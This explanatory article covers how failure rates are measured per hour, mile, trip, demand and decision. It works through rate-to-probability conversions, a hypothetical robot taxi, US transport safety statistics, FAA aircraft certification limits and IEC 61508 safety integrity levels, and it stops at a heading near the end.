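# Exposure units for failure rates: per hour, per mile, per episode and per decision

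## What a failure rate measures and how to convert between units

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use in which they happen. Airlines, carmakers, insurers, safety regulators and researchers who test AI systems all work with such rates. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reliability theory began as a tool that nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to calculate profitable premiums.

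The numerator of a failure rate is the number of failures, and somebody has to decide what counts as one. NIST leaves that decision to the engineer and the customer, and applies the same analysis to a failing aircraft as to a factory tool that drifts slightly out of specification. Counts can differ even for an event as definite as a death. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, put road deaths in the first half of 2025 at 17,140, or 1.06 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 18,846 deaths for the same months and a rate of 1.16. Dividing each count by its rate gives almost the same mileage, about 1.62 trillion, so the rates differ by roughly a tenth because the death counts differ.

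The denominator of a failure rate is the exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for failure. Wundersitz and Hutchinson (2008), in *Identifying and improving exposure measures*, a review for road-safety researchers in South Australia, start from an equation: number of crashes = rate × exposure. They give the example of truck drivers, who may have more crashes a year than car drivers because they drive more. To find out whether a group has a higher crash rate or just drives more, researchers need to measure how much each group drives as well as count its crashes.

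Opportunities for failure are hard to observe, so people count something that stands in for them. *Definitions and Concepts*, a chapter on pedestrian and cyclist safety from the US Federal Highway Administration, lists eight published definitions of exposure, most of which come down to the number of chances for a crash. The measures used in practice vary much more. Researchers have divided by pedestrians passing a point, streets crossed, miles walked, hours walked, trips made and the population of the area. It is also unclear when a pedestrian is exposed. Someone on a sidewalk well away from traffic may not be, nor may someone crossing an empty street, but both add to the total hours walked. According to the chapter, researchers mostly settle such questions by what data they can get.

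The stand-in is the exposure unit: an hour, a mile, a trip or, for a machine that acts in discrete steps, a decision.

### Rate, expected count, probability and hazard

Suppose a factory keeps 100 pumps running for 1,000 hours, replacing any that break, and sees five breakdowns. The exposure is 100,000 pump-hours, and the observed failure rate is 5 per 100,000 pump-hours, or 0.00005 per pump-hour. With only five breakdowns, this is a rough estimate of the underlying rate, which is the average number of failures to expect per pump-hour. A more reliable product fails less often, which leaves less data to prove that it is reliable. NIST calls this the paradox of reliability analysis.

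Multiplying the rate by a planned exposure gives the *expected count*. If the factory plans 400,000 pump-hours next year, it should expect 20 breakdowns. This figure is an average over many such years, and the factory may well see 15 or 26 in any one of them. NIST derives the same quantity by plotting the running total of failures for each of many similar systems and averaging the curves. The height of the average curve is the expected count up to that time, and its slope is the rate.

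A *probability* lies between zero and one and is meaningful only for a stated amount of exposure, as in "a 5% chance of failure in 1,000 hours". Epidemiologists use separate names for probability and rate, as the FHWA chapter explains. Cumulative incidence is the number of people injured divided by the number at risk, while incidence density is the number injured divided by the total time everyone spent at risk. If 50 of a town's 10,000 cyclists are injured in a year, the cumulative incidence is 0.5%. If the 10,000 rode for two million hours in total, the incidence density is 25 per million hours. If everyone rode twice as much under the same conditions, the incidence density would stay the same and the yearly cumulative incidence would roughly double.

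*Hazard* is the rate of failing at a given moment among items that have not yet failed. A pump that broke last week is therefore left out when calculating the hazard of pumps now five years old. NIST compares hazard to a speedometer reading of 45 mph, which applies to that instant and may change in the next. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, formally defines it as the probability that an item fails in a short interval, given that it has survived to the start of that interval, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length approaches zero.

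The meaning of "failure rate" varies between fields. NIST uses the term only for the hazard of items that are not repaired, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for systems that are repaired and returned to service. In transport statistics and most general use, a failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, averaged over the period the data cover.

### From a rate to a probability

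Take a machine that makes n attempts at something. Each attempt fails with probability q, and the outcome of one has no influence on the others. The machine gets through a single attempt with probability 1 − q. It gets through two with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q), and through all n with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Either it gets through all of them or it fails at least once, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

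NIST multiplies in the same way for a computer whose two processors must both survive if the computer is to work.

If each attempt fails independently with probability q, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Many people multiply n by q instead, but that gives the expected number of failures, which is higher than the probability when there is more than one attempt. For two attempts, the product is 2q and the probability is 2q − q². They differ by q² because the product double-counts the case where both attempts fail. If q is 1%, the difference is trivial over ten attempts, where the product is 0.1 and the probability is 0.096. Over a hundred attempts, the product is 1, which as a probability would mean certainty, while the true probability is 0.634.

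For a machine that runs continuously the argument needs one more step. Let the hazard be constant at r failures per hour and let the machine run for t hours. Cut the time into n short slices, each t/n hours long. The chance of failing within one slice is close to r × t/n, so the chance of surviving all of them is close to (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, this expression settles on exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. Therefore

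chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−rt).

The product rt is again the expected count, if the machine returns to service after each failure. The two figures compare as follows.

| Expected count (rate × exposure) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0009995 |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

When the product of rate and exposure is small, it overstates the chance of at least one failure by a fraction of about half the product. The overstatement is about 5% at a product of 0.1 and 0.5% at 0.01, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Above about 0.5, the expected count and the probability differ too much to be used interchangeably. An operator budgeting for accidents needs the expected count, but the probability matters more if a single accident would end the whole programme.

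When the hazard changes over time, the more general formula for the chance of failure is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. In NIST's worked example, a car's fuel pump runs 800 hours a year with a hazard that rises as it ages, and about 30% of such pumps fail within five years.

A probability can also be converted back to a rate. If the probability over a time t is p, the constant rate that would produce it is r = −ln(1 − p)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. Health economists routinely make such conversions. The study protocol *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the pair of formulas to turn published rates of cancer relapse and survival into the probabilities needed for its model of Belgian cancer care. Dividing a probability directly to get the figure for a shorter period is inaccurate when the probability is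 large. For example, if a device has a 50% chance of failing within a year, a twelfth of that is 4.2%, but twelve months at 4.2% each add up to a yearly chance of only 40%. Converting to a rate first gives the correct answer. The rate is −ln(0.5) = 0.693 per year, or 0.058 per month, which makes the monthly probability 5.6%.

### A robot taxi in six units

A hypothetical robot taxi shows how one machine's record looks in different units. The taxi makes 10 driving decisions a second, and one in 10¹⁰ (ten billion) ends in a catastrophe, here a crash that kills one person. It averages 30 mph, makes 10-mile trips, and works 10 hours a day all year.

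Each conversion multiplies the rate per decision by the number of decisions in the new unit. At 10 decisions a second, the taxi makes 36,000 decisions an hour. It covers 30 miles in that hour, so it makes 1,200 decisions a mile and 12,000 on a 10-mile trip.

| Exposure unit | Decisions in one unit | Expected catastrophes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mile | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
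| 10-mile trip | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hour | 36,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Year of one taxi | 131 million | 0.0131 |
| Year of 10,000 taxis | 1.31 trillion | 131 |

All six rows describe the same taxi. With 10,000 such taxis on the road, the expected count is 131 deaths a year, or one every 2.8 days, even though one error in ten billion decisions and one catastrophe in 76 years (0.0131 a year) both sound nearly perfect.

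The row for miles allows a comparison with human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for all US roads in 2025. The taxi's rate is 12 per 100 million, about eleven times as high. To match the national average, it would have to fail about once in 110 billion decisions. The comparison is rough, since the national figure mixes motorways with city streets and sober drivers with drunk ones, but a factor of eleven is large enough to allow for some error. The problem would be hard to see from the rate per decision alone, because there is no familiar figure for deaths per human driving decision to compare it with.

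"Once in 76 years" is an average rate for one taxi, whose first catastrophe could come at any time. With a constant hazard, a taxi has a 1.3% chance of at least one catastrophe in its first year and a 63% chance over 76 years. For the fleet, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.36 per day. If the taxis fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 30% on a single day and 92% within a week.

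### What the conversions require

Converting between units requires a conversion factor, such as decisions per second, miles per hour or miles per trip. These factors describe how people use the machine, and they can change while its safety stays the same. If engineers double the taxi's decision frequency to 20 per second and it drives exactly as before, its failure rate per decision halves, but its failure rate per mile and the number of people it kills don't change.

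Differences in the conversion factor can also reverse a ranking. For example, a shuttle bus that averages 15 mph, slower than the taxi, might have 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ catastrophes per hour. Its rate per hour is a third lower than the taxi's, but its rate per mile is a third higher, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. On these figures, a city moving people a fixed distance would choose the taxi, while someone who sits in the vehicle for a fixed shift would be safer in the shuttle.

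The exchange rate is enough to restate a past record in another unit. If we know a fleet's total hours and total miles, we can convert its failures per hour to failures per mile, however unevenly the failures fell. Using the taxi's hourly figure to predict failures on other streets, at another speed or in its tenth year of service also requires assuming that the hazard is constant in the chosen unit. A hazard that is constant per hour is not constant per mile unless the speed is constant too. Suppose the taxi spends half its hours at 10 mph and half at 50 mph. Its average speed is still 30 mph and its overall rate per mile is still 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. But if the hazard per hour is the same at both speeds, each slow mile carries five times the risk of each fast one, whereas if the hazard per mile is the same, each fast hour carries five times the risk of each slow one. We can only tell which description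 is right from data on where the failures happened. Wundersitz and Hutchinson warn that crashes do not always rise in proportion to driving, in which case neither description fits.

Independence matters when calculating the chance of at least one failure. For a single machine over time, it is enough that the hazard stays at q for as long as the machine survives, because the chance of surviving n steps is the product of the chances of surviving each step given survival so far. For several machines running side by side, their survival chances can be multiplied only if the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. Machines running copies of the same software may well violate that condition.

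Expected counts can be added even when the taxis' catastrophes are not independent. A grid can show why. It has a row for every day and a column for every taxi, with a 1 in each cell where that taxi had a catastrophe on that day. Each column adds up to one taxi's total, and each row adds up to the fleet's total for one day. The column totals and the row totals have the same sum because both include the same 1s, whether those are scattered over the grid or all in one row. The fleet's expected count is therefore the sum of the taxis' expected counts, a property called the linearity of expectation.

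A regulator who looks only at the expected number of catastrophes cannot tell whether they happen steadily or in rare, large disasters. Suppose the taxis never crash independently, but on average once in 76 years a faulty software update crashes all 10,000 on the same day. Each taxi still averages one catastrophe in 76 years, and the fleet still averages 131 a year. But the chance of any catastrophe in a given year is now 1.3%, whereas with independent taxis at least one was almost certain.

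The expected count is the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Whether or not failures are independent, the probability of at least one cannot exceed that sum or fall below the largest individual probability. For the taxi fleet on a single day, these limits are 0.36 and 0.000036, a factor of 10,000 apart. Assuming independence gives 0.30, near the upper limit.

### The denominators of the US transport agencies

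*Develop common denominators for safety measures*, a Bureau of Transportation Statistics proposal preserved in a 2009 web archive, describes the many denominators US transport agencies were using at once. The programmes for general aviation (flying outside the airlines) and recreational boating mainly counted deaths or injuries because they had no reliable measure of exposure. The highway and truck agencies had some exposure data but chose to use counts. NHTSA and the railroad regulator divided by vehicle miles, commercial aviation by flight hours, and the Coast Guard's maritime safety programme by the number of workers. For railroad crossings, the denominator was the product of two mileages, one for each kind of vehicle that might collide. The bureau concluded that this variety makes comparison "unworkable" and can hide important risks.

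Exposure units still vary, despite the earlier complaint. The table shows some of the targets in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025).

| Activity | Numerator | Denominator | Target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road traffic | Deaths | 100 million vehicle miles | 1.18 |
| Passenger vehicles | Occupant deaths | 100 million passenger-vehicle miles | 0.73 |
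| Public transit, collisions and derailments | Deaths and injuries | 100 million miles in passenger service | 278.3 |
| General aviation | Fatal accidents | 100,000 flight hours | 0.91 |
| Commercial aviation, on the ground | Weighted index of runway risk | Million operations | 0.38 |
| Large trucks and buses | Deaths | None | 4,839 |
| Railroad employees | Deaths in train operations | None | 3 |

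The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard reports fewest boating fatalities in more than 50 years* (2025) gives a 2024 rate for recreational boating of 4.8 deaths per 100,000 registered vessels. The number of registered vessels is a weak measure of exposure because a boat that spends the year on a trailer counts as much as one that goes out daily.

The department has one target for the rate of road deaths and another for the count, and in 2025 it met the first but missed the second, according to NHTSA's estimates. The rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, below the limit of 1.20, but the count was 36,640, which is 182 above the limit of 36,458. The estimates imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, and at that mileage 36,458 deaths correspond to a rate of about 1.09. The count target was therefore considerably stricter than the rate target, although the plan lists them together. The rate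 has continued to fall since. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, when Americans drove 11.1 billion more miles than in the same quarter a year earlier.

The number of failures and the failure rate can move in opposite directions. The Federal Aviation Administration's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) shows fatal accidents rising from 192 in fiscal 2021 to an estimated 195 in fiscal 2024, while the rate fell from 0.75 to 0.68 per 100,000 flight hours. The rate fell because pilots flew more. These figures imply that flight hours rose from about 25.6 million to 28.7 million.

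Misstating a unit can mislead readers more than choosing a poor one. For airlines, the department's plan sets a ceiling of 4.4 deaths "per million persons on board", while the federal government's page on the same goal, *Aviation Safety*, gives it as 4.4 per 100 million. The second figure is surely the intended one, since the plan reports an actual rate of 0.0 for fiscal 2024, but a reader who had only the plan would think the ceiling was 100 times higher than it is.

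Converting to a common unit lets us compare two of these modes, but it requires some assumptions. The FAA's figures for fiscal 2024 include 337 deaths in general aviation, or 11.8 per million flight hours. The road rate for 2024 was 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. If cars average 30 mph, that is 0.36 deaths per million vehicle hours, and general aviation is about 33 times as deadly per hour. If light aircraft average 120 mph, their rate is 9.8 deaths per 100 million miles, about 8 times the rate for cars. The ratio per hour is four times the ratio per mile because the assumed aircraft speed is four times the assumed car speed. Both speeds are guesses, and neither ratio accounts for how many people each vehicle carries.

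## Per hour of operation: aircraft certification and industrial safety systems

Before a new airliner can enter service, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that failures in systems such as the flight controls, hydraulics and electrics will almost never cause a crash. If the manufacturer uses failure rates to do this, it gives them per flight hour. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules sets the requirement, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one way to meet it.

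Engineers first list the *failure conditions*, which are the ways that one or more failures or errors can affect the airplane or the people in and around it. One example is losing every flight-deck display while flying in cloud. Engineers then grade each condition by severity, and the grade determines how often it is allowed to happen.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
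|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit for a catastrophe, 10⁻⁹ per hour, equals one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody can run a test that long, so engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts.

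### The case for hours

Hardware faults accumulate with time. A running pump or circuit board can fail in any hour, whether or not the pilot needs it at that moment. The FAA tells manufacturers to use each component's "mature" failure rate, which applies after early manufacturing defects have appeared and before the component wears out. During that period, the chance of failure per hour is roughly constant. If a component would wear out within the airplane's life, the manufacturer can set a replacement time.

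A common unit also lets engineers combine failure rates for different functions. A rudder and a fuel valve are aboard for the same flight hours, so engineers can add their hourly failure rates and compare the total with a single limit. They could not sensibly add failures per rudder movement to failures per valve opening. Common criteria matter more as systems become more interconnected. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanied the circular, replaced criteria that had differed from system to system. Manufacturers had complained that they could not tell which criteria applied to systems that new technology had merged.

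Some engineers consider the hour the natural unit for passengers too. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, notes that accident statistics are also given per flight and per departure, but argues that time of exposure "relates best to our lives". A 100-year life is about 876,000 hours, so one fatal accident per million hours is roughly one per such lifetime.

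*Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the anonymous engineering website MathPages, defends per-hour rates on different grounds, arguing that hours can stand in for distance. It takes deaths per passenger-mile as the fundamental measure. If a catastrophic accident kills everyone aboard, the number of passengers cancels out, leaving accidents per airplane-mile. Large jets all cruise at about 550 mph, so their miles are proportional to their hours.

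This second defence works only for aircraft of similar speed. Concorde, for which British regulators devised the limit, cruised more than twice as fast as other jets, so the same hourly limit allowed it fewer than half as many accidents per mile. According to Vincent, the European regulator EASA planned to apply a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. That limit allows an air taxi cruising at 150 mph nearly four times as many accidents per mile as it allows a jet.

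### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). They estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the airplane's systems, and concluded that severe accidents caused by system design should happen less than once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

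That was a budget for all system failures together. To check it directly, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the airplane and add up the results, which the regulators considered onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

All three inputs are round numbers. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, takes a tenth of that to get 4 × 10⁻⁷, and explains the budget of 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement. On his account, regulators wanted systems four times as safe as existing ones, whereas on the FAA's account they held systems to roughly their existing share. Nobody counted conditions to arrive at the figure of 100. An airplane with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, would meet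 every individual limit but exceed the budget threefold. If most of the conditions were far below the limit, the same airplane could stay well within the budget.

The FAA says it has kept these figures because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are aids for judging hazards that engineers can control statistically, and a design can meet them and still fail certification. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" by what it expects over the life of every airplane of the type. If experience shows that a catastrophic condition can happen, a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough to call it extremely improbable. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

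The calculation also leaves out much of the risk. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, including their software, it relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The original budget covered only a tenth of severe accidents. An airline whose airplanes meet every limit could therefore have an accident rate far above 10⁻⁷ per hour without contradicting the certification figures.

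### The average flight

The FAA calls its measure the "average probability per flight hour". It defines this as the number of times a failure condition should occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total operating hours. Despite its name, the measure is a rate. Engineers normally calculate it in four steps:

1. They estimate the average flight by dividing the expected hours of the airplanes in service by the expected number of flights. They also estimate how long each phase lasts, from takeoff to landing, and add taxi time where it matters.
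2. They calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs on one such flight. For a single part that works at the start, this is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the part's hazard added up over all the phases. The hazard can differ between phases and can be zero in some.
3. They average this probability over many flights, because a fault that nobody notices can persist from one flight to the next.
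4. They divide the result by the length of the average flight in hours.

The FAA's worked example shows how a hidden fault enters the calculation. The average flight lasts 2.5 hours. An active part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. A second part can fail without anyone noticing, at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has failed is 0.004. If losing both parts is catastrophic, the probability of a catastrophe on the last flight before a check is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.004 = 10⁻⁹, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. That is within the limit, but the FAA still rejects the design because a separate rule caps the chance of such a hidden fault at one in 1,000. Checking the second part every 250 hours would reduce that chance to the cap.

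Engineers disagree about the third step. For hidden faults, the circular's final formula takes the probability that the part has failed by the end of a flight and divides it by the number of flights. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author claims to have helped write the industry standard on these methods, objects that the formula can't be applied because it doesn't specify which flight. If it means the last flight in the series, the result is the average chance that the fault *arises* on a flight, whereas the earlier method averages the chance that the fault is *present*. According to MathPages, EASA still uses the earlier method.

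In the MathPages example, a hidden fault that leaves an airplane one failure away from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights in that state if mechanics find each fault after 10 flights, and 70,000 if they find it after 10,000. The fault arises equally often in both cases, but the risk is 1,000 times as high in the second. The objection is convincing on this point, although the FAA's separate cap on hidden faults limits the risk from catastrophic combinations.

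Flight length affects a redundant system's failure rate per hour even when every part has a constant hazard per hour. MathPages considers systems that fail only if all their parts fail on the same flight, with every part working at takeoff. On a 10-hour flight, a system of four parts that each fail about once in 1,800 hours is as reliable as a single part that fails once in 10 billion hours, provided that the four parts fail independently. Such redundancy allows a system of ordinary parts to reach a very low failure rate, and it is why the FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

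With two such parts, a double failure is more likely per hour on longer flights. Halving the length of the flight halves each part's chance of failing, so the chance that both fail falls to a quarter. Dividing that by half as many hours gives half the original rate per hour. Using an average flight length can also miss some dangers. The FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that may become critical only on a flight longer than the average, and asks for a better model in such cases.

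### The one-hour exception

Some failures matter only in one phase of a flight. A landing gear fault may be harmless in cruise but catastrophic on touchdown, so its chances to cause a crash depend on the number of landings rather than the hours flown. If its probability is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing and the average flight lasts 10 hours, dividing by 10 gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures.

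Paragraph 7.6.1.4 of the FAA circular rules out that division. If a failure condition occurs only in certain phases of flight, the manufacturer must divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. The result for the landing gear is then 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which does not meet the requirement, even though the FAA interprets "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ to allow up to three times that limit, and sometimes more in individual cases.

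| Average flight | Averaged over the flight | Under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 hour | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA makes this exception so that a risk concentrated in a few minutes is not averaged over hours of uneventful cruise. Without the exception, the same landing gear could pass on a long-haul airplane and fail on a short-haul one, even though each landing would be equally dangerous.

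MathPages regards that difference as correct. In its example, a system has a hazard of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during the first half hour of each flight and none afterwards, or 10⁻⁸ per takeoff. Over 10 million flight hours, an airplane type that makes 10-hour flights takes off a million times and has a 1% chance of a catastrophe from this system. A type that makes 2-hour flights takes off five million times and has about a 5% chance. Averaging over the flight gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for the first type and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the second, in proportion to the risk each creates over the same distance. Under the exception, both would score 10⁻⁸ and fail.

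Both calculations are sound, but averaging limits the risk per hour, and therefore roughly per mile, while the exception limits the risk per flight, a measure similar to deaths per boarding in transport statistics. The FAA does not apply the per-flight limit consistently. A system with a steady hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour passes on a 10-hour flight, even though it exposes each passenger to a risk of 10⁻⁸, ten times what the exception allows for a landing system. To give passengers equal protection on every flight, a regulator would have to limit the risk per flight for both systems.

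According to MathPages, the 1982 and 1988 versions of the circular contained vaguer forms of the exception, and an expert group deleted it from a 2002 draft. The FAA restored it in its 2022 proposal and kept it despite objections from several commenters, so the US method differs from EASA's.

Elsewhere the FAA uses whichever unit suits the event. If a hidden fault depends on takeoffs and landings, its exposure time should be in flight cycles. The circular's list of accepted probabilities for outside events gives tail winds per flight, severe gusts per flight hour, and several events in both units. For those events, dividing the per-flight figure by the per-hour figure gives the flight length that the conversion assumes. This is about 1.7 hours for lavatory fires, 6.7 hours for exceeding the maximum operating speed, and 36 minutes for the need to jettison fuel, which is implausibly short.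 The two fuel figures may have been swapped, since reversing them gives 1.7 hours.

### Demands and hours in IEC 61508

Factories, refineries and chemical plants often have safety systems that sit idle for years. A valve that shuts off the gas when pressure climbs too high may never have to close, and its failure harms nobody unless the pressure rises while the valve is out of action. Other safety functions may work continuously. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, therefore uses two units. For functions that are rarely needed, it uses the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For functions in frequent or constant use, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives the same reason for the split.

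The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

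The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the same ranges per demand and also expresses them as risk reduction factors, with a SIL 4 function reducing risk by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists matching ranges per demand and per hour.

In every row the figures differ by a factor of 10,000. The likely explanation is that a year has 8,760 hours and that the standard changes units at about one demand a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* supplies the link. For rarely used protection, the required probability of failure on demand follows from the rate of accidents that the plant can tolerate and the rate of demands:

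accidents per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand.

One demand a year is 1/8,760 demands per hour. A function at the upper end of SIL 4 fails on one demand in 10,000, which allows 10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour. This is close to the upper end of SIL 4 in the hourly column, 10⁻⁸. A given level therefore means about the same accident rate in either unit at the changeover.

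The two columns diverge away from the changeover. The accident rate for the same function falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with one demand in 10 years and rises to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 50 demands a year, which is only SIL 2 on the hourly scale. The probability per demand is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to stop using it once demands become frequent.

The measure per demand also depends on maintenance because, as in an airplane, faults can stay hidden until someone tests for them. Suppose an idle valve develops dangerous faults at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only a test reveals them. The chance that the valve is out of action rises from zero just after a test to roughly the fault rate times the test interval just before the next test, so the average is about half that product. With yearly tests, the average is 0.0088, which falls in SIL 2. With monthly tests, it is 0.0007, which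 falls in SIL 3. If the same hardware worked continuously and each fault caused an accident at once, its hourly rate would put it in SIL 1. On these figures alone, the same hardware can fall into three levels, depending on how a plant uses and tests it.

### Which mode fits a learned controller

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, divide the standard's uses into three modes. Demands on a function come less than once a year in low-demand mode and more often in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, demands are always present as part of normal operation.

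A learned controller that acts continuously, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or regulates a reactor, most resembles a function in continuous mode. Its errors can cause harm even when nothing else has gone wrong, as when a bad steering command causes a crash on an ordinary road. By that analogy, the controller's failure rate should be measured per hour. A separate device that stops the vehicle when the controller makes a dangerous mistake is in low-demand mode if such mistakes happen less than once a year, and the relevant figure is then the share of them that it misses. If the controller makes one every week, the device's failure rate should also be measured per hour.

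The analogy justifies measuring a learned controller's failures per hour of operation, but it does not justify using the standard's calculations. Those calculations apply to random hardware failures, which arise as parts age and which testing and repair can remove. A learned controller's mistakes come from its design and training, so an unchanged controller can repeat the same mistake whenever similar inputs return, even after a restart. Operators can count its failures over many hours of service and divide by the hours, but engineers cannot calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, as they do for a hydraulic system.

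## Per mile or per trip: transport statistics and automated driving

Road agencies and robotaxi companies nearly always count failures per mile, whereas aircraft engineers count them per hour. Most transport statisticians treat a death as the catastrophic failure. Robotaxi companies mostly count crashes with injuries instead, because deaths in their fleets are still too rare to give a reliable rate.

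### The case for miles

A rate per mile measures harm against the service that transport provides, which is getting people to their destinations. A trip to an office 10 miles away provides the same service whether it takes 15 minutes or an hour. A rate per hour makes slow vehicles look safer because they take more hours to cover the same distance.

Miles are also easy to record. Every car has an odometer, and governments publish yearly totals of vehicle miles, but few drivers log their hours at the wheel. Because records of human driving are in miles, comparing a new kind of vehicle with human drivers requires its mileage too.

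Miles can be counted per vehicle or per passenger. A bus carrying 40 people covers 40 passenger miles for every vehicle mile. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* reports 0.003 deaths per 100 million passenger miles for US air travel in 2023, 0.53 for cars and trucks, and 30.6 for motorcycles. Rates per passenger mile help a traveller choose how to travel, while rates per vehicle mile are better for measuring how much harm each vehicle does, including to people outside it.

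### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Suppose driving agent A fails twice per million hours and travels at 60 mph, while agent B fails once per million hours and travels at 20 mph.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours | 2 | 1 |
| Miles covered in a million hours | 60 million | 20 million |
| Failures per million miles | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Expected failures in a million 60-mile journeys | 2 | 3 |

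A fails twice as often per hour as B but goes three times as fast, so B is safer per hour and A is safer per mile, as with the shuttle bus and the robot taxi. The ranking reverses whenever the faster agent's speed is higher by a larger factor than its hourly failure rate.

Counting by trip can reverse the ranking again. If A makes 30-mile trips and B makes 5-mile trips, A has one failure per million trips and B has one per four million. Comparing them by trip is useful if the trips serve the same purpose, such as doing the week's shopping at a distant store or a near one, but misleading if B's passengers need six trips to get where A's passengers go in one.

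Real drivers show a similar pattern. Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, counted US drivers killed in one-car and two-car crashes from 2002 to 2012. They used national travel surveys from 2001 and 2009, which together covered about 204,000 drivers, to estimate how much each age group drove. The table gives the death rates of two groups of women as multiples of the rate for women aged 60 to 69.

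| Exposure unit | Women aged 21–29 | Women aged 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 1.65 | 1.54 |
| Minute | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Mile | 1.32 | 2.08 |

The older women's death rate is 58% higher than the younger women's per mile, 7% lower per trip and 6% higher per minute. The confidence intervals overlap for the per-trip and per-minute differences. The gap is much larger per mile because the older women's trips are shorter and slower, averaging 5.2 miles at about 21 mph, compared with 9.0 miles at about 32 mph for the younger women.

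### Crashes do not rise in proportion to miles

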